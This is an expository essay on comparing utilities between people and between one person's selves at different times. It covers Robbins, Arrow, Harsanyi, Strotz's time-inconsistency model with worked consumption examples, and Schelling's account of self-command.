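# Comparing Preferences Between People and Between One Person's Selves: Strotz, Schelling and the Divided Self

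## What it takes to compare the preferences of two people or two moments

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, such as that Anna would gain more from something than Ben would lose, or that Ben is worse off than Anna. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether such judgements have any factual content. A similar problem arises within a single life, because people's preferences change. Someone who makes a plan often wants something else when he has to carry it out hours or years later. The economists Robert Strotz, in 1955, and Thomas Schelling, in the 1980s, held that weighing the self who plans against the self who later acts raises the same difficulty as weighing one person against another.

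Someone has a ticket to a Mozart concert, cannot go, and wants to give it to a friend. As Harsanyi (2008) pointed out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the giver will surely consider which friend would enjoy the concert most, and answering that means comparing what goes on in two different minds.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described a case involving only himself. If he could decide now not to eat dessert at dinner, he would. "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences," he wrote. He knows that when dinner comes he will want the dessert and eat it, without having learned anything new in between.

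Most changes of preference involve no such conflict. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight books a hotel room with a television, because she wants to be able to act on that preference in the evening. The conflict arises when a traveller expects to want the film and for that reason asks for a room without a television. Schelling found it natural to describe such people as if two selves took turns in command, though he preferred not to commit himself on whether there really are two. Here "self", or "dated self", means a person at one time, with the preferences held at that time. It does not imply that the morning diner and the evening diner are separate persons.

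### From preferences to numbers

Economists start with a preference ordering, which is a ranking of options. The notation x R y means that the party doing the ranking considers x at least as good as y. R is an ordering if it is complete (for any x and y, either x R y or y R x) and transitive (if x R y and y R z, then x R z). Strict preference, x P y, means that x R y holds and y R x does not.

A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x R y. If the evening diner likes cake better than fruit and fruit better than nothing, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. This kind of utility function is called ordinal because the sizes of the gaps between the numbers don't mean anything yet.

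Gambles give the gaps a meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) ranks all the gambles as that person does. Set cake at 1 and nothing at 0. Now look for the gamble between cake and nothing that the diner finds exactly as good as fruit for certain. If it is the one with a 60 per cent chance of cake, fruit gets 0.6. The step from nothing to fruit is then larger than the step from fruit to cake, 0.6 against 0.4, and this is a fact about choices: the diner would rather have fruit for certain than toss a coin for cake or nothing. Harsanyi gave the general version. The gain from A to A′ exceeds the gain from B to B′ exactly when the person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an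 even chance of B′ or A. (Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that such numbers only record a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed.)

But the 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we had set cake at 50 and nothing at 10, fruit would have come out at 34 and every choice among gambles would have been the same. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over gambles, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Replacing u with au + b is called rescaling, and a person's choices determine his utility function only up to rescaling.

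That freedom is harmless only when there is one party with one set of preferences. Suppose Anna and Ben both want the concert ticket, and the giver adds up their utilities.

| | Anna | Ben | Sum | Ben, doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gets the ticket | 3 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 3 |
| Ben gets the ticket | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **4** |

The ticket goes to Anna on the original numbers, but to Ben if his numbers are doubled. Ben still wants the ticket exactly as he did before, and he would make the same choice in every gamble. Since neither friend has changed, the giver can't tell from their preferences which sum is right.

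### Units and levels

The giver lacks a unit comparison, which is a judgement that one party's gain is larger than another's loss. Ranking options by their sums of utilities requires only this comparison. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers raises the sums for both options equally, so it does not matter where anyone's zero lies.

Other rules, such as maximin, need a level comparison, which is a judgement that one party is better off than another. Maximin chooses whatever is best for the worst-off party, so applying it requires knowing who is worst off. In the original table, the worst-off friend has 0 either way, so maximin gives a tie. If we add 1 to both of Ben's numbers, the worst-off friend has 1 if Anna gets the ticket and 0 if Ben does, so maximin gives it to Anna. If we instead add 1 to both of Anna's numbers, maximin gives it to Ben. In all three cases, the sum is one point higher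 if Anna gets the ticket.

Utilitarians maximise the sum of utilities, so they need unit comparisons. Rawls's difference principle judges a society by the position of its worst-off members, which requires level comparisons if position is measured by utility. In later work, Rawls defined the worst off by their share of "primary goods" instead. Harsanyi thought everyday comparisons are mostly about units, as in the ticket example.

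Comparisons of levels and comparisons of differences are partly linked. Someone who takes utility to be merely ordinal can compare levels across people but not differences, since differences have no meaning for him even within one person. But if he accepts the utility numbers derived from choices between gambles, comparing levels commits him to comparing differences too. If Anna in situation A is exactly as well off as Ben in B, and Anna in A′ exactly as well off as Ben in B′, then Anna's gain from A to A′ equals Ben's gain from B to B′, and this fixes the ratio between their units of utility. The argument assumes that the two lives overlap at two different levels of welfare, which seems a safe assumption for most pairs of people.

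### Robbins's objection and the Pareto criterion

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that no one can find out whether such a comparison is true. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution, which starts from the premise that the more income a person has, the less he values a little more of it. The argument concludes that a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about how one person ranks uses for his own money, but he rejected inferring from it a claim about two people.

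He compared two disagreements. If we disagree about whether A prefers n to m, we can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, we can ask them both, but each may insist that he has more. We can test their blood, but that would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Introspection does not help either, since A cannot see into B's mind. And if a visitor from another civilisation announced that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste, we could call the valuation hateful but could not refute it.

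Robbins thought it convenient to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption are unstable. He objected to economists presenting this value judgement as a finding, not to people making comparisons. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938 (reprinted 1997), he called the practical implications of his differences with his critic Roy Harrod very slender.

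The argument shows, as the ticket table does with numbers, that each party's choices taken separately cannot settle a comparison. It is weaker as an argument that there is nothing to settle. Harsanyi replied that we estimate other people's satisfactions from what we know of human psychology, often badly, and that a judgement can easily be mistaken without being meaningless. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) objects to the strict standard of meaning that Paul Samuelson and Arrow later applied in welfare economics. By that standard, it is also meaningless to ask whether an experimental subject has thoughts and feelings or is an insentient thing programmed to imitate human behaviour. Few people would accept that, and anyone who doesn't accept it needs a better reason for rejecting comparisons of satisfaction.

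Even so, economists largely followed Robbins. By 1950, when Kenneth Arrow surveyed the position in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, they had moved to a weaker idea of the best outcome, the Pareto criterion. One state is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. A state is optimal if no one can gain without someone else losing. This criterion doesn't require comparing units or levels between people, but it decides very little. Giving the ticket to Anna and giving it to Ben are both Pareto optimal, so the criterion doesn't help the giver choose. Arrow gave the example of a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing it could leave everybody better off, given a suitable redistribution of income, but many redistributions would achieve this, and each favours different people. He also saw no reason for a society to consider only changes that hurt nobody,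 unless it wants to treat the status quo as sacred.

### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow then asked whether any rule could do better with rankings alone. Each party i has an ordering Rᵢ of a set of options. A rule f takes the list of orderings ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ and returns a collective relation R. P denotes the collective's strict preference. The now standard version of the theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), has five conditions.

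- Unrestricted domain: f gives a result for every possible list of orderings.
- Social ordering: R is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no party d such that x P y whenever x P_d y, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every party ranks x against y the same way in two lists, then f ranks x against y the same way for both.

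With two or more parties and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

Two parties are enough to see why, and Arrow wrote out his original proof for two. Suppose party 1 gets its way on some pair of options where they disagree: 1 prefers x to y, 2 prefers y to x, and the collective ranks x above y. Let party 1 rank the options x, y, z and party 2 rank them y, z, x. The collective puts x above y by supposition and y above z by unanimity, so by transitivity it puts x above z. But party 2 prefers z to x, so party 1 gets its way on that pair too, and by independence it does so whenever the two disagree about it. Repeating the argument with the letters changed extends this result to every pair, which makes party 1 a dictator. The only alternative is for the collective to be indifferent whenever the two disagree, which is also impossible. Let party 1 rank x, y, z and party 2 rank z, x, y.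 Both prefer x to y, so the collective does too. They disagree about y and z, so the collective is indifferent between those, and x must rank above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so the collective must be indifferent between those, which contradicts ranking x above z.

The independence condition rules out comparisons of preference strength. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell an example about five kindergarten children. Four prefer x to y because they get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth prefers y to x because he has a fatal illness, which is cured under y and kills him under x. A rule that satisfies independence must treat this case exactly as it would if the four and the fifth disagreed mildly about the colour of a wall.

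Arrow restated his result as showing what happens when interpersonal comparisons are excluded. Measuring each party's utility more finely does not help by itself. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds when each party has a full utility function, as long as one party's utility cannot be compared with another's. Blackorby and Bossert therefore regard richer information, including comparisons of well-being, as the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

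Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 looks at first like that escape. Suppose every party's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, with utility functions u₁, …, uₙ. Suppose the preferences of whoever judges on behalf of all of them satisfy the same conditions, with utility function W. And suppose the judge respects agreement: if every party finds x at least as good as y, so does the judge, and if in addition some party strictly prefers x, the judge does too. Then there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that

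W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

Roughly, respect for agreement means that W can depend only on the parties' utilities, and since W and all the uᵢ are averages over the outcomes of a gamble, only a linear dependence works for every gamble. This does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi's judge faces one fixed set of preferences and does not need a single rule that treats every possible set consistently, pair by pair.

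Harsanyi drew a strong conclusion from modest-looking premises but, as Peitler and Schlag note, he did not identify the weights. In the ticket example, the judge should favour Anna if 3w₁ is greater than 2w₂ and Ben if it is smaller, and the theorem is compatible with either. Doubling Ben's numbers and halving his weight leaves W unchanged, so a weight has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. Choosing the weights means making the unit comparison that Robbins said no observation could support.

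The same problem arises if we replace Anna with a diner in the morning and Ben with the same diner in the evening. The morning diner has 3 if there is no dessert and 0 if there is; the evening diner has 2 with dessert and 0 without. The sum favours skipping dessert, but doubling the evening diner's numbers reverses the result. The arithmetic is the same as for Anna and Ben, but the evidence may differ. Robbins relied on the fact that A cannot look into B's mind, whereas the evening diner remembers the morning, and the morning diner has eaten many desserts before. The two also share a body and a bank account, and the same person will live with the result. Does any of this supply the common unit that Anna and Ben lack?

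## Strotz's model: why tomorrow's self rejects today's plan

The morning diner and the evening diner disagree about dessert, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Strotz (1956) worked out when such a disagreement must arise in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (also cited as 1955, because the journal volume covers both years). He imagined someone with a fixed stock to use up over a known period, such as a man rationing fresh water on an ocean voyage. The man makes the best plan he can, and both the length of the voyage and his enjoyment of water each day turn out as he expected. If he is free to reconsider halfway, he generally won't keep to the plan unless he discounts the future in one particular way.

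### The best plan as seen today

Let C(t) be the rate at which he drinks at time t, from the start of the voyage at t = 0 to its end at t = T. When he decides at time τ, he ranks whole plans by

U_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt.

The integral adds up his satisfaction over every moment of the voyage. The function u gives the satisfaction from drinking C(t) at time t, and each extra cup adds less than the one before. The discount function λ weights that satisfaction by how far t lies from the moment of decision. Strotz set λ(0) = 1, so the present counts in full.

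That last step only fixes a scale. Every dated self uses the same u, but we can still rescale each self's total separately, so the formula does not determine how to weigh one self's total against another's.

Suppose he plans at τ = 0. Write u′(t) for marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from drinking slightly more at time t. In the best plan,

λ(t) u′(t) = constant, for every t from 0 to T.

If this product were higher on Tuesday than on Friday, he would gain overall by moving a cup from Friday to Tuesday, so the plan would not have been the best one.

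### Planning again

At some later time τ he looks at the water he has left and divides it afresh. The same reasoning applies, but he now measures distance from τ:

λ(t − τ) u′(t) = constant, for every t from τ to T.

The constant can differ from the first one. For the old plan to survive, its marginal utilities must satisfy both conditions at once, and they can do so only if the ratio λ(t)/λ(t − τ) is the same for every t from τ onwards. At t = τ the ratio is λ(τ)/λ(0), which is λ(τ). So

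λ(t) = λ(τ) λ(t − τ).

He might reconsider at any time, so this must hold for every τ. In other words, the weight at a distance of a + b must always equal the weight at distance a times the weight at distance b. The only smooth discount functions with that property are

λ(t) = kᵗ, for some constant k.

Strotz reached this result slightly differently, by equating the percentage rates at which λ falls in the two conditions. Under exponential discounting, as economists call it, the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every further day. Conversely, if λ(t) = kᵗ, the later self's weights are the earlier self's weights divided by k^τ. This only rescales the weights, so the two selves make the same choices about everything still to come. Strotz called this the harmony case. For example, if such a person decides in 1956 how to split his spending between 1957 and 1958, he makes the same decision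 again in 1957.

An impatient person can still stick to his plans. A man who gives next year a tenth of this year's weight, and the year after a hundredth, will run through his money quickly without ever going back on a plan. Strotz reported a colleague's remark that someone who keeps breaking his plans may behave more conservatively than a consistent planner with a low discount factor k.

Barro points out in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey had seen the problem in 1928. Ramsey described a conflict between generations rather than between one person's selves. He noticed that if we discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and everything later at a low one, we would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, but the people alive in 2000 would compare them at the high one.

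Strotz took as a premise that it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it was best at an earlier date. Defenders of resolute choice reject this, because they think having made a plan can be a reason to carry it out.

### Distance and calendar date

Strotz distinguished two kinds of discounting that economists had commonly treated as one. In his example, the weight that someone gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on how far off that day is, and also on the fact that it is his birthday. If distance matters, the weight changes as the day approaches, and probably rises, whereas it stays the same if only the birthday matters.

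A person will want to change his plan as time passes only if he discounts years by their distance from the present, rather than by their calendar date. Take someone who gives three successive years the weights 1, ½ and ½. If the weights are attached to calendar years, he still values the second and third years equally when the second year comes, and he keeps his plan. If they are attached to distance, the second year now has a weight of 1 while the third still has ½, and he wants to change the plan.

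According to Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, plans made at different dates agree if and only if the weight that a person at date t gives to date s has the form σ(s)/σ(t). Each date then has a fixed importance σ(s), which can follow any pattern, and dividing by σ(t) scales all the weights by the same factor. Exponential discounting is the only case in which the weight depends only on the time between t and s.

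### The β-δ form

Strotz thought that most people's discount functions are not exponential and that most people overvalue whatever is close at hand. The argument so far does not show this, and his evidence for it was casual. People resolve to start saving next month. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough beginning on the day they enlisted, although they could have settled their affairs before signing. Sellers of used cars advertised that nothing would be due for two months, though Strotz conceded that people also buy on credit for other reasons. Psychologists later tested the pattern in experiments.

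Most economists now write it in a form that comes from Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*. At time t, the person maximises

u(c_t) + β[δ u(c_{t+1}) + δ² u(c_{t+2}) + δ³ u(c_{t+3}) + …].

The factor δ represents ordinary exponential discounting. If the factor β is below 1, it reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion, which is called present bias. At time t, the next two periods have weights βδ and βδ², a ratio of 1 to δ. One period later, their weights are 1 and βδ. The later self therefore cares more about the first of those periods, relative to the second, than the earlier self did, and the plan fails.

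Phelps and Pollak were writing about generations, each of which cares more for its own consumption than for that of its descendants. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied their formula to a single person. He chose it because it is easy to work with and resembles the hyperbolic curves, steep at first and then flatter, that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. He suggested a β between one half and two thirds over a year. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, call his step a significant conceptual leap. It is easy to see why a generation would distinguish sharply between itself and unborn strangers, but harder to see why a person would do so between this year and all his other years. The standard model of conflict within a person thus began as a model of conflict between people, though this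 does not show that the two conflicts are alike in every respect.

### The 100-unit example

Someone has 100 units to spend over three periods, with no interest and no other income. Her utility from consuming c units in a period is ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so her marginal utility is 1/c. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so she gives every later period half the weight of the present one.

The first self maximises

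ln c₁ + 0.5 ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃, where c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 100.

Weighted marginal utilities must be equal, so 1/c₁ = 0.5/c₂ = 0.5/c₃. Consumption is therefore proportional to the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. She plans to consume 50, 25 and 25.

She consumes 50. The second self then has 50 left and maximises

ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃, where c₂ + c₃ = 50.

The weights are now 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. She takes 50 × 1/1.5 = 33.3 and leaves 16.7 for the third self. The outcome is 50/33.3/16.7 instead of the planned 50/25/25.

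Each self can evaluate both courses from her own period onwards.

| | 50/25/25 | 50/33.3/16.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First self: ln c₁ + 0.5 ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃ | **7.13** | 7.07 |
| Second self: ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃ | 4.83 | **4.91** |
| Third self: ln c₃ | **3.22** | 2.81 |

Adding up a column would take a unit comparison between the selves, and the calculation contains none.

### Being unaware, and precommitting

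Strotz described three ways such a person might behave. She may not recognise the problem, in which case she makes a new best plan at every moment and follows each one only until she makes the next. Strotz called such people spendthrifts, and Pollak later called them naive. Strotz had thin evidence for them. He pointed to payday sprees among poorer Americans, which the researchers he cited had attributed to the anxiety of living on low and irregular incomes.

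A person who does foresee the conflict (Pollak calls her sophisticated) may try to precommit by removing her later options or attaching a penalty to them. In the example, the first self would like to lock 25 units away until the third period, and would give up as much as about 2.9 of her 100 units for the lock. With the remaining 97.1 units and a lock, she could consume 48.5, 24.3 and 24.3, which she values at 7.07, the same as 100 units without a lock. Strotz took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, "although I could use the interest!" He also mentioned Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and joining the army. He expected people to regret such steps later, at least for a while, since otherwise they would not have needed to take them.

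Strotz's explanation for why people don't precommit all the time was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. If the roof leaks in the second period, the second self can't use the 25 locked units to repair it, even though the first self would have approved. Uncertainty is also why people pay to keep options open, which Strotz judged to be of "overwhelming importance" for the details of future behaviour. A lock that opened in genuine emergencies would help, but the second self has a strong incentive to claim an emergency to get her extra 8.3 units.

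Laibson also pointed out a legal obstacle. The first self could promise to pay a third party unless the second self saves, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty that exceeds the other side's actual loss, and the third party loses nothing if the second self fails to save. He suggested that people instead use illiquid assets, such as pensions and houses, which they cannot quickly turn into cash. At the end of 1994, over two thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets were illiquid. This figure indicates people's opportunity for commitment, not their desire for it. As Tyson objects, people buy houses for other reasons, and tax-favoured pensions may reflect the designs of governments and employers more than savers' self-control.

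### Consistent planning and Pollak's correction

When she can't bind herself, the sophisticated person can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz called this consistent planning. In the example we find it by starting from the end. The third self consumes whatever she gets. The second self, given any amount W, consumes two thirds of it and leaves one third. The first self can't change that, so if she consumes c₁ she gets

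ln c₁ + 0.5 ln[⅔(100 − c₁)] + 0.5 ln[⅓(100 − c₁)].

The two fractions only add a constant, so she maximises ln c₁ + ln(100 − c₁). This gives c₁ = 50 and an outcome of 50/33.3/16.7, the same as she would consume without foresight.

Strotz solved his own version differently, and he got it wrong. He worked in continuous time and let each self control a very short interval. Each self should have been deciding how much to consume now and how much to leave for later, but Strotz held fixed the total it consumes in its interval, so it could choose only how to spread that total over the interval. That choice depends only on how fast λ falls at a distance of zero. He therefore concluded that a consistent planner acts like an exponential discounter who applies this immediate rate forever.

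The example allows only a rough analogue, because Strotz said he had not finished the case with one decision per period. Halving the weight at every step gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and consumption of 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3. The second self would follow this plan, since 28.6 is the two thirds she would choose to consume of the 42.9 she receives. But the first self values the plan at 7.05, and she can get 7.07 by consuming only 50 instead of 57.1. So the plan is not the best of those that later selves would follow.

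The economist Robert Pollak corrected the mistake in 1968. Encarnacion describes Pollak's procedure in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. The person reconsiders her plan at a finite number of dates. Pollak works out what she will do at the last date for every stock she might have left, then uses that to work out what she will do at the date before, and so on back to the start. He then shrinks the intervals between the dates toward zero. With logarithmic utility, the result is the same path that the naive person follows, which differs from Strotz's solution. Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

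The error in Strotz's solution can be large. Barro considered a consumer with logarithmic utility and no end date, whose discount rate is 52 per cent a year for the immediate moment and falls towards 2 per cent within a few years. Without commitment, she behaves as if she discounted at a constant 5.2 per cent, an average of her rates over all distances in time, whereas Strotz's solution would have her discount at 52 per cent for ever.

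Encarnacion himself was not persuaded by Pollak. He argued that working backwards treats later decisions as constrained, which amounts to assuming some precommitment. He proposed that the person simply adopt an exponential function that gives the present, relative to the future as a whole, the same weight as her original one. The objection seems mistaken, because the first self in the calculation above does not constrain the second, but only predicts her. The proposal also needs every later self to go on using the substitute function, and Encarnacion gives no reason why they would. (With logarithmic utility and no end date they would have no reason to depart from it, because his rate then turns out to equal Barro's.)

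Economists now treat consistent planning as a game in which a person's self at each date is a player who moves once. A solution, which *Variance strikes back* (2025) calls an intra-personal equilibrium, is a set of choices that no self would want to change, given what the later selves will do. These games do not always have a single clear solution. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) say in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* that Strotz's rule may not be well defined when a person has infinitely many options. In *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) found many equilibria in a model of successive governments, because each government's choice depends on what it expects the next one to do.

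Even if there is only one equilibrium, it may not be good for the person. Marín-Solano and Navas (2009), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, remark that optimality "plays no role here", since what is optimal for one self is generally not optimal for the next. In the 100-unit example, the first and third selves both prefer 50/25/25 to the equilibrium. The first self can use consistent planning to decide what to do given how her later selves will choose, but this doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Strotz doubted that the idea of respecting a consumer's wishes had any meaning for such a person.

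### Why logarithmic utility is a special case

The naive and the sophisticated person consume the same amounts only because utility is logarithmic. Knowing that the second self will overspend gives the first self a reason to save less, because each unit saved will do less good, but also a reason to save more, because less will be left for the later periods. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel exactly. Here is the same example for three utility functions, with β still at one half.

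| Utility of c units | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 66.7/26.7/6.7 | 69.0/24.8/6.2 |
| ln c | 50/33.3/16.7 | 50/33.3/16.7 |
| −1/c | 41.4/34.3/24.3 | 41.1/34.5/24.4 |

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, proved the general result for utility functions of this family and any number of periods. The sophisticated person saves more than the naive one if marginal utility falls faster than it does with logarithmic utility, and less if it falls more slowly. Which of them saves more does not depend on the discount function. With √c, becoming aware of the problem makes the first self spend more, so teaching people about their present bias won't always make them save more.

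With logarithmic utility, her consumption alone also doesn't reveal the conflict. The amounts 50, 33.3 and 16.7 are in the ratio 3:2:1. Someone who permanently gave the three calendar periods the weights 3, 2 and 1 would choose the same amounts and never revise her plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits a 1981 paper by Donaldson and Selden with the general point that, with such preferences, an unchanging utility function can account for everything the person consumes. To find out whether her selves disagree, we would have to ask about her plans or see whether she would buy the lock.

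### Reversals and lasting changes

Strotz's man abandons yesterday's plan "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way" and not because he has learned something. In the 100-unit example, the same formula describes both selves. Each gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything after it, and only the date of the present has moved. In this sense one can say that the person's preferences never change. Galperti and Strulovici say this of the people in their own model, who are still time inconsistent.

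Becoming a parent can change what satisfies someone, not just how far away her satisfactions are. A woman who used to care about travel may come to care more about a child's schooling, and may continue to for the rest of her life. Foresight does not distinguish the two kinds of change, since people can also foresee a change of values and may even try to prevent it. A better test is whether the earlier and later selves disagree about dates that are still far off for both. In the β-δ model, today's self and tomorrow's self agree about any two periods that lie in the future for both of them, and disagree only when one of those periods arrives. The parent and her earlier self may disagree about how to spend money ten years from now, and waiting will not bring the earlier preference back.

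The two can also be hard to tell apart from outside. Strotz supposed that most people start life overvaluing the near future and that their parents train them to be prudent. In some people, he thought, the training changes the discount function. They have new tastes, and precommitment no longer attracts them. Others keep the old discount function and learn only to behave consistently. They still bind themselves when they can, and sometimes lapse into what Strotz called "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

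## Strotz and Schelling's view that the selves cannot be compared

When the first self in the 100-unit example locks 25 units away, the second self gets less than she wants. At the end of his paper, Strotz asked whether we should let people do such things to themselves. Should a man be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure? If someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, which wish should a court respect? Economists often answer such questions by appealing to consumer sovereignty, the principle that a consumer's own preferences are the standard for judging what he ought to get. But the maker of the trust wanted one thing when he signed and wants another now, and the principle doesn't specify which preference counts. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty has no meaning in such cases. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals,"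 he wrote, and choosing among them raises the familiar problems of comparing different people's utilities.

### The brothers and the estate

He illustrated this with a family of brothers who live on the proceeds of an estate. Each brother cares about his own utility and, with various weights, about everyone else's. Each year the oldest decides how to divide the proceeds and then dies, and control passes to a brother with different weights. A head of the family who foresees this can tie up money in an irrevocable trust, or be especially generous to his favourites now because his successor won't be.

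With a few simplifications, this becomes the 100-unit example. Suppose three brothers share a fixed stock of 100 units. Each spends only during his own year as head and counts a younger brother's utility at half his own. With logarithmic utility, the oldest plans a 50/25/25 split, but the second brother spends 33.3 and leaves the youngest 16.7. A trust that holds 25 units for the youngest would secure the oldest brother's plan, as the lock did for the first self. An outsider who wanted to respect the family's wishes would have to choose which brother's wishes to respect. He could instead ask whether the disputed 8.3 units would do more good to the second brother or to the youngest, but that would be a unit comparison between two people.

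Since the numbers are identical, a rule based only on preferences must give the same answer for the brothers as for the woman with three selves. This is a sound argument against settling her conflict from her preferences alone. It leaves open whether we know more about her than about the brothers, for instance because she remembers her earlier years.

The economist A. C. Pigou had seen people's short-sightedness as a reason for the state to influence how much a country invests. Strotz asked on what basis the state would decide. Ramsey had held that all dates should count equally, but if a limited stock is divided equally among endlessly many generations, each gets nothing. Strotz tentatively proposed trusting people's decisions about years still some way off, but otherwise left the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

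### Moods with a referee and selves without one

Schelling needed only two selves, and he began his Tanner Lectures by setting aside the changes of mood that cause no trouble. People like different foods at breakfast and at dinner, and someone can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night. A person who has just eaten breakfast has little interest in dinner, but he can still say sensibly what he'd like to eat that evening. A week at the seaside now may compete for money with a ski holiday next winter, but he doesn't deny in either mood that the other is legitimate. Schelling compared the person who budgets for both to a parent sharing out benefits among children, as if a timeless "superself" treated the passing selves evenhandedly.

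So he did not think that satisfactions at different times are incomparable as such. The holidaymaker compares them whenever he makes a budget, and each of Strotz's selves does so when applying a discount function. The trouble starts when two selves disagree about what should happen on the same occasion and no superself stands above them. One self wants to smoke whenever it is in command. The other wants no smoking at all, whoever is in command. According to Schelling, no agreed system of weights exists for taking both into account. (He noted that two other writers on self-control, Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, do include a referee in their models. He wasn't sure whether they saw something different or only used a different method.)

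Schelling gave an example from his childhood in an earlier essay, *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980). After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision, but a cold boy woke in the night, too cold to fetch the blanket, and resolved to put it back the next day. At bedtime the warm boy was in charge again, and he always made the same choice.

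Schelling also considered whether such selves differ only in how heavily they discount the future, as Strotz's do, but found this strained. It would take a discount rate of 100 per cent an hour, or even a minute, to explain why someone furiously scratches his hives. And a man who resolves in December to run three miles every morning may do so because he has forgotten how unpleasant running is, not because he is especially far-sighted. If so, his two selves differ in what they notice and value, and we can't make the 100-unit example's assumption that they share one utility function and differ only in their weights.

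Schelling's selves also come back, unlike the brothers, each of whom rules once and dies. Because only one self is present at a time, the smoker and the abstainer "cannot sit down to talk", as a review in Partisan Review (1984) put it, though a bargain might seem to suit selves who will face the consequences of each other's choices for years. Schelling imagined each self hiring a lawyer who could make and enforce a deal, but he added that such a deal would have no legal standing. Without an enforceable deal, each self has to anticipate the other. People keep liquor, televisions or car keys out of the house, and give up harmless uses of them, because the other self would abuse the opportunity.

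### Ahab and the hot iron

In the film of *Moby Dick* that Schelling saw at twelve, the ship's blacksmith approaches Captain Ahab with a red-hot iron to cauterize the stump of his leg. Three seamen hold Ahab down while he begs them not to let the blacksmith burn him. He knows what will happen to an untreated wound, and until the iron touches him he understands the stakes at least as well as anyone present. The sailors ignore him, and later he shows no regret and bears them no grudge.

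Most people think that the sailors did right, and an obvious reason is that Ahab would thank them. Schelling himself had given a similar reason in 1980. He imagined someone who has to endure five minutes of extreme pain and can then stop it by hitting a button. If he stops it, he goes through the same thing every day until he endures thirty minutes without a break. Schelling thought that many people would never last the thirty minutes. He wrote that if he were the victim, a friend with the chance to disconnect the button would do so, "and afterwards I would thank you".

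By 1982 Schelling wondered what Ahab's thanks for having his leg burned prove. If you hurt one person to save another, the second person's thanks don't show that you were right, and the Ahab who thanks you is not the one in pain. A calm request beforehand is no better evidence, because it is easy to be brave about an iron that is nowhere near. Schelling also imagined telling Ahab, after he has recovered and thanked you, that the other leg is infected too. He asked whether Ahab would withdraw his thanks for fear that you would take them as permission. Forgetting can also produce gratitude. After Schelling's wife gave birth under a sedative, someone told him that the drug didn't make it hurt less, but only kept her from remembering.

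Schelling could find no way to establish whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth. If the blacksmith had to burn Ahab's leg to keep Schelling alive, most economists would say that nobody can determine whether the two men together gain or lose. Schelling concluded that he was no better able to decide when he was both the person being burned and the person who would otherwise die.

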